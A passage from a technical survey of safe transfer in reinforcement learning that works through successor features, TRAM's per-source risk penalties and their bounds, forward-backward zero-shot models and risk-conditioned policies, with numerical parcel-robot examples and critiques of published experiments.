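A negative β makes the agent avoid risk, and β = 0 gives back the ordinary average. Successor features supply both terms of the approximation. If Σ(s, a) is the covariance matrix of the discounted feature sums, which records how much they vary and how they vary together, the score of an action under one source is

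ψ(s, a) · w + (β/2) wᵀ Σ(s, a) w.

An operator can change w, β or both after training and get new scores immediately. The GPI theorem also holds for the entropic utility, with errors that grow in proportion to the number of steps left in the episode.

Gimelfarb and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a grid in which moves sometimes go astray and two types of trap end the episode. Both types carry a 20-point penalty in one source task, and neither carries any penalty in the other. In the new task, only one type is penalized. With β = −0.1, the combined policy used parts of both source policies to form a new, fairly safe route that was the best available for a risk-averse agent. Scoring the same source policies by their average returns failed to find this route, even though each was the best risk-averse policy for its own task.

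In the parcel robot example, the 5 per cent chance of a 100-point crash gives the corridor a mean of 76.8 and a variance of 0.05 × 0.95 × 100² = 475. The back route has a mean of 74.0 and no variance, so the robot switches to it once β falls below about −0.012. However, the approximation understates the danger of rare, large losses. At β = −0.1, it gives the corridor a utility of 53.0, whereas the exact formula gives 11.7. Σ is also hard to estimate because each estimate relies on an estimate of ψ, and errors in ψ carry over to Σ. For the robot-arm task, Gimelfarb and colleagues therefore learned the distribution of returns instead.

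Now suppose the manager closes the corridor because of loose panels, but no panel fell during training. The corridor returned 81.8 points every time, so its variance is zero and no value of β makes the robot avoid it. If people on the back route delay the robot by varying amounts, a penalty on variance favors the corridor even more. Chehade and colleagues note that a predictable path can cross a dangerous area and that a safer one may vary more for harmless reasons. The engineers could still give the corridor a negative weight in w, but this would protect the robot only by changing the mean.

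### TRAM: one penalty for each source

TRAM (Test-time Risk Adaptation via Mixture of Agents) instead measures risk by where each source policy spends its time. The engineers train every source for reward alone. Chehade and colleagues argue that cautious training would make the sources too similar, removing routes that look risky under one guess about the future and turn out to be the safe ones under another. The method then runs as follows:

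1. Before deployment, the engineers estimate one occupancy dⱼ for each source j. In a small grid they can solve a system of linear equations. For a robot with continuous movements they count where simulated runs go, discounting later steps, or train a model to predict it.
2. When somebody describes a hazard, the operator chooses a risk formula ρ and a risk weight c. The software computes ρ(dⱼ) once for each source.
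3. If the operator has set a cut-off δ, the software drops every source with ρ(dⱼ) > δ.
4. At each step, the agent finds Qⱼ(s, a), the value of each action under each remaining source and the current reward. Successor features are the fast way to do this. Learned critics or simulated runs also work.
5. It computes the score Sⱼ(s, a) = Qⱼ(s, a) − c ρ(dⱼ) and takes the action with the highest score under any source.

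With n sources, |A| actions and k features, scoring takes about n × |A| × k multiplications per step. For four sources, nine actions and 12 features, that is 432 multiplications, which is trivial for any processor. This count excludes running the networks that produce ψ, which takes more computation. Each source's risk is a single stored number.

A strict cut-off may drop every source. All the scores are then minus infinity and the rule can't select a source, so the engineers need a fallback such as stopping.

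### Three ways to measure the risk

For a hazard at a fixed place, Chehade and colleagues use a barrier. Let H be the set of dangerous states, d(H) the share of its time that a source spends there, and τ the largest share the operator will tolerate:

ρ_barrier(d) = −log( τ − d(H) ).

The penalty rises slowly at first, then grows without limit as the share approaches τ. The logarithm is undefined when the share reaches or exceeds τ, so the software has to drop the source.

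If no one can draw the hazard on a map but some past behaviour is known to be safe, the operator can penalise departures from it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence compares a source's occupancy d with the occupancy d̄ of the safe behaviour:

ρ_KL(d) = Σ d(s, a) log( d(s, a) / d̄(s, a) ), summed over all states and actions.

Suppose the safe behaviour spends 10 per cent of its time in the corridor and 90 per cent elsewhere. A source that splits its time equally between the two has a risk of 0.51. A source that never enters the corridor still has a risk of 0.11, because the formula measures difference from the safe behaviour, whether or not that difference is harmful. A source that spends any time where the safe behaviour never goes has infinite risk.

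Local volatility measures how much the reward varies from step to step:

ρ_var(d) = Σ d(s, a) r²(s, a) − ( Σ d(s, a) r(s, a) )²,

where r² stands for the expected squared reward. The appendix of the TRAM paper divides the last term by (1 − γ)², which mixes two scales. A constant reward of 1 should have no variance, and with γ = 0.9 that version gives −99, which would turn the penalty into a bonus. The corrected formula also needs care. If the parcel robot earns nothing after its delivery, the corridor policy scores 81.1 and the back route 73.4, so the corridor looks more volatile merely because the 100 points arrive sooner. Volatility suits tasks with a steady reward, where fluctuation is a sign of trouble.

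The same appendix lists further formulas, among them limits on energy use and on jerky movement.

### A worked example

Suppose that in one state two sources give these values to going left and going right, and that the tolerance is τ = 0.25:

| | Value of left | Value of right | Share of time in the hazard | Barrier risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 10 | 7 | 0.20 | −log 0.05 = 3.00 |
| Source B | 6 | 8 | 0.02 | −log 0.23 = 1.47 |

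The logarithm is the natural one. The scores then depend on the risk weight:

| Risk weight | A, left | A, right | B, left | B, right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c = 0 | 10 | 7 | 6 | 8 | Left |
| c = 1 | 7.00 | 4.00 | 4.53 | 6.53 | Left |
| c = 2 | 4.01 | 1.01 | 3.06 | 5.06 | Right |

The choice switches at c = 1.31, where 10 − 3.00c equals 8 − 1.47c. A cut-off of δ = 2 would drop source A and send the agent right for any c.

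The tolerance τ matters as much as the weight c. With τ = 0.21, source A is almost at the limit and the switch comes at c = 0.68, whereas with τ = 0.5 the two risks are closer together and the switch comes only at c = 4.26. An operator who relaxes the tolerance without changing c therefore also weakens the penalty, perhaps unintentionally.

Both actions of a source carry the same penalty, so the penalty can change which source TRAM selects but not which of that source's actions scores higher. For source A, left scores higher at every c. If every source in a library has the same risk, TRAM chooses the same actions as GPI.

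Each source's penalty is also the same in every state. The parcel robot's corridor source spends 18 per cent of its time in the closed corridor, and with τ = 0.25 and c = 6.1 the robot correctly goes round the back. But if it starts a delivery near the desk, with the corridor behind it, the corridor source would reach the desk in 5 steps, for 95.1 points, and the back-route source in 12, for 88.6. Neither would meet a loose panel, but the penalties differ by 8.0 points, so the robot takes the longer way. This mistake delays the delivery by a few seconds, but the opposite mistake is dangerous. If someone sets the robot down inside the corridor, the back-route source may lead it under the panels to rejoin its usual path, and the source's penalty stays low because it is rarely in the corridor.

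Switching between source policies creates a further gap, because the combined policy may divide its time among states differently from any one source. Chehade and colleagues therefore present the score as a practical approximation and include a term for the mismatch in their guarantees.

### Adding the hazard to the reward

A simpler option, shown in the first table, is to make the hazard a feature and give it a negative weight. The penalty for each source and action then depends only on the hazard steps still ahead. Near the desk, neither source has any hazard steps ahead, so the robot takes the 5-step route. Inside the corridor, the back-route source is penalized for every step it would take under the panels.

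For some risks this does everything TRAM does and more. If the risk is simply the share of time in the hazard, ρ(d) = d(H), the formula for return from occupancy gives

J − c d(H) = (1 / (1 − γ)) × Σ d(s, a) [ r(s, a) − (1 − γ) c h(s, a) ],

where h is 1 in the hazard and 0 elsewhere. A risk weight of c is then identical to a charge of (1 − γ)c points per hazard step. The problem becomes an ordinary reward problem, and the GPI theorem applies in full. TRAM's extra reach lies in risks that do not add up step by step, such as the barrier and the divergence.

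*Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) shows how to calculate the penalty for risk from a safety limit instead of guessing it. Safety is a second reward with its own weights, so the same ψ gives both a task value and a safety value. The agent maximises the task value plus λ times the safety value, where λ sets the size of the penalty. To find λ, the algorithm starts at zero and picks the best source policy. It then raises λ if that policy is less safe than required, or lowers it if the policy is safer, and repeats both steps with smaller and smaller changes. The calculation uses only stored values, so it needs no reinforcement learning on the new task.

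For the parcel robot, suppose the limit is five discounted corridor steps per delivery. The corridor source takes 18.2 and the back-route source takes none, so the algorithm settles at λ = 0.43, the penalty at which the two routes score the same. The robot always takes the corridor if the penalty is slightly lower, which breaks the limit, and never takes it if the penalty is slightly higher, which leaves the allowance unused. The best policy uses the corridor on 27 per cent of deliveries, but a rule that always picks the highest score cannot produce that mixture. Feng and colleagues allow random mixtures of sources when they calculate λ and assume at least one mixture meets the limit.

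This approach depends on features that describe the hazard. If the robot has a feature for the corridor but none for its north end, the engineers can penalize only the whole corridor. *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018) shows that performance guarantees are possible even for rewards the features cannot express exactly, but these guarantees can be very weak. If the reward computed from the features is off by up to η on every step, each policy's estimated value may be off by up to η/(1 − γ), and the combined policy may fall short of the best stored policy by up to twice that. If γ = 0.99 and the features omit a hazard that lowers the reward by one point per step, the shortfall could reach 200 points.

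A designer could give every floor cell its own feature. In a building of 400 cells with four possible moves, successor features would then take 400 × 4 × 400 = 640,000 numbers per source, since the robot needs a forecast for every cell from every state and action. TRAM's single occupancy takes 400 × 4 = 1,600 numbers and can still be used to compute a penalty for any set of cells the manager marks. TRAM saves this space by storing the occupancy of a whole typical run instead of forecasts from each position, so its penalty is the same wherever the robot is.

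### One network in place of the library

A policy library covers only the behaviours that somebody thought to train. Cannon, Gresavage and colleagues (2024) partly overcome this limit in *Stacked Universal Successor Feature Approximators for Safety in Reinforcement Learning* by training a single agent that takes the reward weights as an input. Their test case is a satellite inspecting another satellite, where the importance of saving fuel may change during a mission. Operators can adjust the weights after training, but designers still have to specify the objectives beforehand.

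Zero-shot reinforcement learning removes that requirement. The agent trains on recorded movements without rewards, and should then produce a good policy for any reward function with little or no further computation. Researchers often call such an agent a behavioural foundation model. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines each model for one given dynamical system, so the definition does not cover a change in dynamics, such as a polished floor.

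The best-known version uses forward-backward representations. It starts from the successor measure M(s, a, s′), the expected discounted number of visits to each state s′ after taking action a in state s. Two networks approximate it:

M(s, a, s′) ≈ F(s, a, z) · B(s′) × (the share of the training data at s′).

The vector z names a policy. In the words of *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), F summarises a policy's expected future trajectories and B the possible routes to a state. The value under a new reward is the sum of M(s, a, s′) r(s′) over all states. Inserting the approximation gives

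Q(s, a) ≈ F(s, a, z) · (the average of r(s′) B(s′) over the training data).

That average is a vector of the same length as z, so training can require the policy named z to be the best policy for the reward that z encodes. When a hazard appears, the engineers label a sample of stored states with the new reward, compute the average, and use it as z. The agent then takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (Bagatella, Rupf and colleagues, 2026) restates an earlier theorem that if the approximation were exact for every z, the resulting policy would be optimal for every bounded reward.

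In their experiments z has 50 numbers, which cannot describe every possible arrangement of hazards. Many systems choose z by least squares, which minimises the average squared error of the reconstructed reward. Tu, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models*, point out that this favours the majority of states, and a small hazard almost always covers a minority. Suppose the features can distinguish the corridor from the rest of the building but cannot distinguish between parts of the corridor. Four of the corridor's 40 cells lie under loose panels, and each of the four carries a penalty of 10 points. With equal data from every cell, least squares assigns a penalty of 1 point to every cell in the corridor. If only 1 corridor record in 100 comes from under the panels, that penalty falls to 0.1 points, and the robot drives through.

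Tu and colleagues adjust z by gradient descent to widen the gap between states with high and low rewards, while keeping z close to the least-squares answer. The networks do not change, so this is still zero-update adaptation. The adjustment improved 18 of 20 tasks on one set of simulated bodies and 42 of 45 on a simulated humanoid. Results varied more in mazes, where success with forward-backward features rose from 77.5 to 88.8 per cent in one maze and fell from 51.5 to 45.7 per cent in another. These tasks reward reaching or doing something. To use this method for a small hazard, an engineer would have to set the line between high and low rewards so that it separates the hazard from ordinary floor, and the published results do not test that.

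### Risks that do not add up, and gaps in the data

Standard forward-backward models handle only rewards that add up step by step, which excludes TRAM's barrier and divergence. They also tend to produce policies that never randomise, which cannot split deliveries between two routes. Bagatella and colleagues address both limits with Soft FB, which trains policies with varying amounts of randomness. At deployment, it draws 1,024 candidate vectors z, estimates the occupancy of each vector's policy, scores it with the operator's formula, and keeps the best policy. This resembles TRAM with 1,024 sources, except that the agent follows one policy throughout, so the scored occupancy is that of the policy it follows.

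Soft FB's results on tasks with safety limits are mixed. In a toy problem with a single decision, it scored 0.65 ± 0.52 on a constrained task, while the standard model scored zero. Soft FB needed a separate generative model to predict where each policy goes, and without one it also scored zero. On three simulated walking and running bodies, its constrained scores were not clearly better than those of a policy drawn at random from the standard model. In a maze, both Soft FB and the standard model did clearly better than random.

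Every model of this kind depends on its recorded data. If the records contain only trips along the corridor, F cannot reliably predict what happens round the back, and *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns of extrapolation errors outside the dataset. These errors are especially a problem after a closure, because the new reward steers the robot away from where data are plentiful. With a library of two policies, an engineer can at least see that neither goes round the back.

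Getting the labels can also be a problem. Engineers can label stored states from the manager's map in seconds, but some rewards come from a black box, such as a user's reactions. *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models* (Bagot, Lefort and Matignon, 2026) considers this case, in which the agent has to act to learn what it is being scored on. If the hazard were a live cable, the agent would have to touch the cable to locate it.

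The preparation for each method differs accordingly:

| Method | Store before deployment | Supply when the hazard appears |
|---|---|---|
| Successor features with GPI | Source policies, features that can describe the hazard, and ψ for each source | A weight for the hazard |
| Risk-aware successor features | The same, plus the covariance of the feature sums or a model of the return distribution | Weights and β |
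| Constrained transfer (Feng and colleagues) | The same as for GPI, plus each source's task and safety values from the start | Safety weights and a limit |
| TRAM | Risk-neutral sources, a way to value them, one occupancy each, and a safe reference occupancy if the operator may want the divergence | A risk formula, c, and any tolerance or cut-off |
| Forward-backward model | The trained networks and a sample of states from the training data | A reward for each sampled state |
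| Soft FB | The same, plus in practice a generative model of where each policy goes | A formula that scores an occupancy |

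## What the guarantees and tests of policy re-scoring show

TRAM can handle risks that do not add up step by step, but it gives each source policy a penalty that stays the same in every state. The GPI theorem does not cover such a rule, so Chehade and colleagues proved new bounds for it. They also tested it on small grids, a simulated robot arm, a simulated robot on a flat floor and a pair of language models.

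### How much reward the rule can lose

Let Q be the action value of the policy that TRAM's rule produces, and let Q* be the action value of the policy that earns the most under the new reward, with the risk ignored. The bound on the gap between Q and Q* uses two more quantities.

L is the maximum rate at which the risk can change. For any two occupancies, |ρ(d) − ρ(d′)| ≤ L ‖d − d′‖₁, where ‖d − d′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute differences over all states and actions.

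Cⱼ measures how far the new reward departs from the one on which the engineers trained source j. It adds up the discounted differences between the two rewards, once along the path of the best policy and once along the path of source j. Then

Q*(s, a) − Q(s, a) ≤ minⱼ Cⱼ(s, a) + 2Lc.

If d* and d are the occupancies of the best policy and the combined policy, the bound for reward minus risk is

[ Q*(s, a) − c ρ(d*) ] − [ Q(s, a) − c ρ(d) ] ≤ minⱼ Cⱼ(s, a) + 4Lc.

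Cⱼ improves on older bounds because it excludes reward differences in places that neither policy visits. Suppose the new reward differs from the old one by 5 points per step, but only in a storeroom off the robot's routes. Cⱼ is then zero, while the bound for CAT, an earlier version of TRAM, uses the largest difference anywhere and allows a loss of 1,000 points with γ = 0.99.

The proof has five steps:

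1. Subtract the smallest source risk, ρ_min, from every source's risk. All the scores rise by the same amount, so the robot's choices stay the same. Each source now has an excess risk eⱼ = ρ(dⱼ) − ρ_min, which is never negative.
2. Repeat the argument behind the GPI theorem with these scores. It gives Q(s, a) ≥ Qⱼ(s, a) − c eⱼ for every source j.
3. Source j is the best policy for its own reward, so its value under the new reward is within Cⱼ of Q*. Therefore Q* − Q ≤ minⱼ (Cⱼ + c eⱼ).
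4. The entries of an occupancy add up to 1, so two occupancies differ by at most 2 and no excess risk exceeds 2L. This gives the bound on reward.
5. To include risk, add c times the difference between the combined policy's risk and the best policy's risk. This is again at most 2Lc.

Steps 1 to 4 concern only reward, because Q contains no penalty. A proof that treated Q as already adjusted for risk would omit step 5, stop at 2Lc, and leave out the risk of the policy the robot actually follows. CAT's theorem covered that risk with a separate term, Kc, where K is the largest size the risk can have.

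In step 2, the source with the lowest risk has no excess, so the combined policy earns at least as much reward as that source from every state, provided the stored values are accurate.

The published bounds are much weaker than step 3. In the earlier example with sources A and B, τ was 0.25 and neither source spent more than 0.20 of its time in the hazard, so the barrier's slope, 1/(τ − d(H)), reaches 1/0.05 = 20. Time added to the hazard is also subtracted from elsewhere, so ‖d − d′‖₁ counts it twice and L is half the slope, or 10. At c = 1.31, where the choice switches, 2Lc is 26 and 4Lc is 52, although the action values range only from 6 to 10. Step 3 uses only the actual excess risk of source A, which adds 1.31 × 1.53, or 2.0 points.

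For the parcel robot, the loss limit from step 3 is almost exact. The closure leaves the delivery reward unchanged, so Cⱼ is zero for the corridor source. With τ = 0.25 and c = 6.1, step 3 limits the loss to 8.0 points, and the robot loses 7.8 by going round the back. The 2Lc version allows a loss of 90 points, which is more than the delivery is worth. An operator who wants a usable limit is therefore better off computing the excess risks and not using L.

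These figures hold only if the stored values are right. If the values come from a model with the wrong dynamics, the bound grows by 4γ²Bδ / (1 − γ)², where B is the largest stored value and δ is the largest error in the transition probabilities. If a polished floor sends the robot somewhere unexpected on 1 step in 100, with B = 100 and γ = 0.99, the extra term is about 39,000 points. The term falls below one point only if this happens on fewer than about 1 step in 4 million.

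### Why the bound reveals little about safety

Step 5 does not depend on TRAM. The risks of any two policies differ by at most 2L, so the step would also hold for a policy that chose actions at random.

The comparison policy is also a poor standard for safety, since it maximises reward and ignores the hazard. A robot that always took the closed corridor would match that policy exactly and meet both bounds with no shortfall. The 4Lc bound would still hold if the safest policy replaced the comparison policy, but only because no policy earns more than Q* and 4Lc is large enough to cover every possible difference in risk. Chehade and colleagues state that neither bound guarantees that re-scoring will keep to a hard limit or find the policy with the best balance of reward and risk.

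With the barrier, the theorem also requires that the combined policy and the reward-maximising policy both keep their share of time in the hazard below τ, so it assumes part of what the operator wants to know. If the manager set τ = 0.15, the theorem would not apply, because the reward-maximising policy spends 0.18 of its time in the corridor. Step 3 would still hold for the remaining sources, because it uses only their own risks.

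### Two safe sources can make an unsafe policy

Consider an agent that can move only north or east on this grid:

| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | | | Goal, 10 points |
| Centre | 1 point | Hazard | 1 point |
| South | Start | | |

The north-first source goes north as far as it can and then east, while the east-first source goes east as far as it can and then north. Neither enters the hazard when it begins at the start state, so their risks are equal and the penalty cancels out of every comparison, whatever the value of c.

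With γ = 0.9, the agent compares four options at the start:

| First move | Then follow | Value |
|---|---|---|
| North | North-first | 8.29 |
| North | East-first | 9.10 |
| East | North-first | 7.29 |
| East | East-first | 8.10 |

The combined policy moves north, as the north-first source would. It then follows the east-first source east into the hazard to collect the other bonus. It spends 0.081 of its discounted time in the hazard, while each source alone spends none. A penalty of more than 0.9 points for entering the hazard would help, because the value of 9.10 already includes the hazardous step. Both sources would pass a cut-off on source risk, so setting one would not help.

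For risks that cannot become a charge, Chehade and colleagues measure how far the combined policy strays from its sources. Mixing the source occupancies in all possible proportions gives a set called their hull. The mismatch m is the distance from the combined policy's occupancy d to the nearest point of the hull:

m = min ‖d − Σ αⱼ dⱼ‖₁, over weights αⱼ that are not negative and add up to 1.

If ρ is convex, meaning that a mixture is never riskier than the weighted average of its parts, then

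ρ(d) ≤ Σ αⱼ ρ(dⱼ) + L m, with the weights of that nearest mixture.

On the grid, the nearest mixture is the north-first source alone, and m is 0.49. If the risk is the share of time in the hazard, L is 0.5 and the bound is 0.24, three times the true value of 0.081. The bound is loose, but unlike the main theorem, it depends on what the combined policy does.

Unlike the barrier and the divergence, local volatility is not convex. Suppose one source earns a steady 1 point per step and another a steady 3, so neither has any volatility. A policy that splits its time equally between them has a volatility of 1, but it lies inside the hull, so m is zero and the formula would wrongly give it zero risk.

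To calculate the mismatch m, engineers must run the combined policy, preferably in a simulator, to see which states it visits. Those runs also measure the risk directly, so m is mainly useful for diagnosing whether a bad result comes from risky source policies or from switching between safe ones.

### Whether to train the sources for reward alone

If the library limits what the robot can do, engineers need to decide how to train it. In support of training for reward alone, Chehade and colleagues prove a theorem about regret, the extra risk that comes from having a limited library. For a library S and a required reward V,

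regret(S) = (lowest risk in the hull of S) − (lowest risk of any policy), counting only occupancies that earn at least V.

A library can't do better than the best of all policies, so regret in this form is never negative and smaller is better. If the order of subtraction were reversed, adding policies to a library could only make its score worse.

The theorem compares libraries trained with different degrees of caution. It shows that the reward-only library has the lowest worst-case regret if its hull contains the hulls of all the others. The result follows almost immediately from this assumption, because adding options to a set never raises its minimum. But the assumption that cautious training only removes behaviours needs defending, and Chehade and colleagues acknowledge that reward-only training does not guarantee it.

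This can fail for the parcel robot. If the corridor is the fastest way from the lift to every desk, all the reward-only sources use it. A source trained with a heavy penalty for crashes would go round the back. No mixture of corridor policies visits the back of the building, so in this case only the cautious library contains the safe detour.

It is just as easy to construct the opposite failure, in which every source learned to avoid the corridor and none is useful when the back route floods. By the theorem's logic, a library with both kinds of source is better, because its hull contains the hull of each kind. Even then, regret describes the best available mixture, which TRAM does not search for.

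### Grids and a robot arm

CAT's grid test had a block of dangerous cells between the start and the goal. Entering an ordinary cell earned 0.3 points, a dangerous cell −0.8 and the goal 10. Three source policies learned to maximise reward, and two of them crossed the block. The researchers then tested the algorithm on ten new tasks using the barrier with a tolerance of 0.5, and compared it with the same algorithm using a penalty on the variance of the return.

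The barrier version avoided the danger in almost every task. The variance version did poorly in several, and the researchers name six in which the structure of the risk had changed. In two of these, it never reached the goal. However, the variance version is only a stand-in for the method of Gimelfarb and colleagues, which uses source policies trained to avoid risk.

Ordinary GPI with a larger negative reward for the dangerous cells would have been a more informative baseline. It would have been easy to test in the grid, where every cell had its own feature and only some weights would have had to change. The CAT paper does not include this comparison, so the grid results show that a barrier beats a variance penalty, but not that a barrier is necessary.

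Reacher is the two-joint arm from the earlier tests of successor features. The agent chooses among nine torque combinations, with three torque levels for each joint. The library again held four source policies trained to reach different targets. At test time the researchers set a new target and added a dangerous region. A run counted as a failure if the tip of the arm entered the region.

Over 100 runs with c = 5, TRAM reduced failures, in which the arm entered the region, from 85 per cent under plain GPI to 26 per cent. The arm finished slightly farther from its target on average. The drop in failures is too large for chance to explain, but the result covers only one target, one region and one value of c.

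### A robot that has to get past a barrier

Chehade and colleagues tested TRAM on the simplest navigation task in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks for research on safe reinforcement learning. In this task, a small robot drives to a goal on an empty floor. They added one circular barrier, centred on the diagonal between the middle of the floor and the goal. Over 1,000 episodes, TRAM reduced the share in which the robot entered the barrier from 50.2 to 20.9 per cent.

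Some of the baselines in this test were weak. One imitated an earlier method, SafeDSR, but with frozen estimates that could not fully account for the new barrier. Another imitated the constrained transfer of Feng and colleagues and failed on this task, so the researchers left it out of one of their two comparisons. Plain GPI scored only the target reward. None of the frozen baselines had a penalty for the barrier in its reward, the same omission as in the grid test. The main figures also lack error bars, and the researchers have not released their code.

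A low hit rate can mean that the robot went round the barrier or that it never got far enough to reach it. A further set of tests separates the two, with 39 sources and a nearer goal. It also includes a much stronger rival, a policy that learned this exact task with the barrier in place. The researchers trained it for 750,000 steps with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and a penalty that adjusted itself to aim for a hit rate of 10 per cent. The last column below divides the hits by the number of episodes that reached the goal:

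| Method | Reached the goal | Hit the barrier | Hits per 100 goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on this barrier | 99.7% | 24.0% | 24 |
| TRAM, c = 64,000 | 63.0% | 36.0% | 57 |
| TRAM, c = 128,000 | 36.6% | 29.0% | 79 |
| TRAM, c = 1,000,000 | 10.2% | 8.6% | 84 |

PPO missed its own target by a wide margin, although this was a single training run. With the largest weight, TRAM hit the barrier less often than PPO, but it reached the goal in only a tenth of episodes. The number of barrier hits per goal reached increased with the weight c. Most of the apparent gain in safety at high weights therefore came from robots that did not complete the task.

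The 2025 abstract of this work, *Test Time Risk Adaption with Mixture of Agents*, described TRAM as consistently better than existing methods. The current abstract makes weaker claims but still describes TRAM as preserving reward, which does not fit these results.

Results improved when the researchers halved the barrier's radius and replaced the hit probability p with the penalty −log(1 − p). As c rose from 10,000 to 16,000, hits fell from 41.1 to 21.6 per cent and success fell from 87.9 to 72.0 per cent, so the number of hits per 100 successes fell from 47 to 30.

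Switching between sources also helped here, unlike on the grid with the hazard in the middle. When the robot used one source for the whole episode, the closest result was 46.0 per cent success with 29.3 per cent hits. At a low weight, the robot used one source for about 81 per cent of its steps and two others for nearly all the rest.

Increasing the weight on risk does not always reduce risk. In tests with five barrier sizes, doubling the risk weight c from 128,000 to 256,000 raised the hit rate at four of them. At the largest size, the hit rate rose from 45.0 to 55.3 per cent, while success fell from 43.3 to 39.0 per cent. Chehade and colleagues attribute such reversals to the limited number of episodes, 300 per setting, and to switching among sources with similar risks. Chance alone is a less convincing explanation because the hit rate rose at four sizes. An operator should therefore try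 several weights in simulation and record successes as well as hits.

The right range for c also differs greatly between tasks. It was 5 for the arm and up to a million here, because the sources' stored action values ran from about 100 to 100,000 while the risk was a probability. The average return per episode was between about 0.2 and 2.3, so unless the returns and action values use different scales, the stored values are far too high, which would violate the theorems' assumption that they are accurate.

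The tests also differ from the theory in that the theorems concern the share of time spent in the hazard, whereas these tests penalise the chance of entering it at least once. A robot that clips the barrier briefly in every episode spends little time in the hazard but has a hit probability of 1.

The choice of risk also affects computing time. A stored occupancy can be reused for any new barrier, but a hit probability requires new simulated runs of every source. Each run takes about 0.94 seconds, so 100 runs for each of 39 sources take about an hour in sequence, or a minute and a half with all the sources in parallel. Training PPO took about 40 minutes. TRAM avoids training, but it needs parallel hardware to be much faster, and both approaches need a simulator that includes the new hazard. Once the runs are finished, TRAM takes 2.65 milliseconds to choose an action from a library of 20 sources.

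Chehade and colleagues also checked how many runs are needed to estimate a stored occupancy. For one source, the estimates from 100 and 200 runs differed by only 0.002, on a scale where 1 means no overlap. But the 200 runs included the 100, so the two estimates agreed more closely than estimates from separate runs would.

### Two language models as the library

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Chehade and colleagues treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. Their two sources were Zephyr-Qwen-2-7B and Dolphin-Qwen-2-7B, open models with about seven billion weights each. They took the prompts from Berkeley Nectar, a public collection.

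A reward model, a network that scores responses, supplied the target reward. The risk was the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a source's next-token probabilities and those of a reference model that the researchers regarded as safe. TRAM applied its usual scoring rule at each token, which requires running both models every time.

Without the penalty, the method achieved the highest reward-model score, but GPT-4 did not prefer its responses to TRAM's in most pairwise comparisons. This is a familiar problem with learned rewards. Optimizing too hard for the score produces responses that the reward model overrates. Staying close to a reference model limits this effect.

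The experiment supports the use of a penalty more than it supports TRAM's theory. The penalty depends on a divergence that changes with the text, so it is not a single stored number for each source, and Chehade and colleagues place the experiment outside their guarantees. GPT-4 was the only judge, and it chose the better response, which is not necessarily the safer one. A direct test would specify a new kind of harmful answer after training and count how often the two models still produced it.

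## Giving the policy a new risk level or cost budget

Sometimes only the tolerance for a known harm changes. When the manager lowers the limit on steps the parcel robot may spend near people from 20 per delivery to 5, the robot already has a measure of that harm. Engineers can prepare for such a change by training a policy that takes a safety setting as input along with its sensor data. The setting can be a cost budget or a risk level, which controls how much weight the agent gives to bad outcomes.

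### Choosing by the worst outcomes

Suppose action A returns 10 points with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1, while action B always returns 5. A is worth 7 on average, so an agent that maximises its average return takes A. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) averages only the worst share α of the returns. B is worth 5 at every α. For A, if α is at least 0.1, the worst share includes the entire 10 per cent chance of −20, and returns of 10 fill the rest:

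CVaR(A) = [ 0.1 × (−20) + (α − 0.1) × 10 ] / α = 10 − 3/α.

| Risk level α | Value of A | Value of B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 5 | A |
| 0.6 | 5 | 5 | Either |
| 0.5 | 4 | 5 | B |
| 0.1 | −20 | 5 | B |

This calculation requires the spread of returns as well as the average. Distributional reinforcement learning trains a network to predict, say, ten equally likely returns for each action. For A, one of them is −20 and nine are 10, so the lowest five average 4, as in the table. The network learns from a rule like the one for action values: the return from this step has the same distribution as the reward plus γ times the return from the next step.

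CVaR is also the lowest possible average return if each outcome can become up to 1/α times as likely as it was in training. At α = 0.5, the 10 per cent chance of −20 becomes 20 per cent, and the average is again 4. An operator who sets α = 0.5 therefore prepares for bad returns to become up to twice as common. This is why setting a risk level can help when conditions change, such as when a floor becomes slippery, as well as when a manager wants less risk.

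The Wang metric, borrowed from insurance pricing, reweights all the outcomes, whereas CVaR uses only the worst share. It ranks the outcomes from worst to best and replaces each cumulative probability p with Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + β), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With β = 1, the weight of A's bad outcome rises from 0.10 to 0.39 and A's value falls to −1.7. The agent switches from A to B at β = 0.31, and a negative β makes it seek risk.

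### One policy for many risk levels

An agent with a few actions can reuse its predicted returns when α changes, averaging a different share of them for each action and comparing the results. A robot that picks its speed from a continuous range has too many actions to compare this way. In *Risk-Conditioned Distributional Soft Actor-Critic for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Choi, Dance and colleagues (2021) therefore feed the risk level to both the network that chooses the action and the network that predicts the returns. They wanted a wheeled robot that could be careful around pedestrians without becoming too timid to go through a narrow passage.

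*Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019) had already presented a policy that operators could adjust after deployment. Its method models returns as a normal distribution, which fits skewed risks poorly. Action A has a mean return of 7 and a standard deviation of 9. A normal distribution with those values has a CVaR of −0.2 at α = 0.5 and −8.8 at α = 0.1, but the action's true CVaRs are 4 and −20. The approximation is too cautious at moderate levels and not cautious enough at extreme ones. Schubert and colleagues point out that conditioning a policy on many risk levels also takes far more training experience.

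Schneider, Frey and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Risk-Aware Quadrupedal Locomotion using Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy of this kind for ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They used the Wang metric and drew a random β between −1.5 and 1.5 with each walking command. On a simulated obstacle course, the robot descended steep stairs on every attempt with the cautious setting but would not climb a 55-centimetre barrier. With the bold setting, it usually got over the barrier but fell on the stairs most of the time. The shortest route included both obstacles, so an operator taking it would have to change the setting on the way.

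They then told the real robot to walk up two steps of different heights. These counts follow from the published percentages:

| Setting | 27 cm: refused | 27 cm: failed | 27 cm: succeeded | 41 cm: refused | 41 cm: failed | 41 cm: succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Neutral | 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
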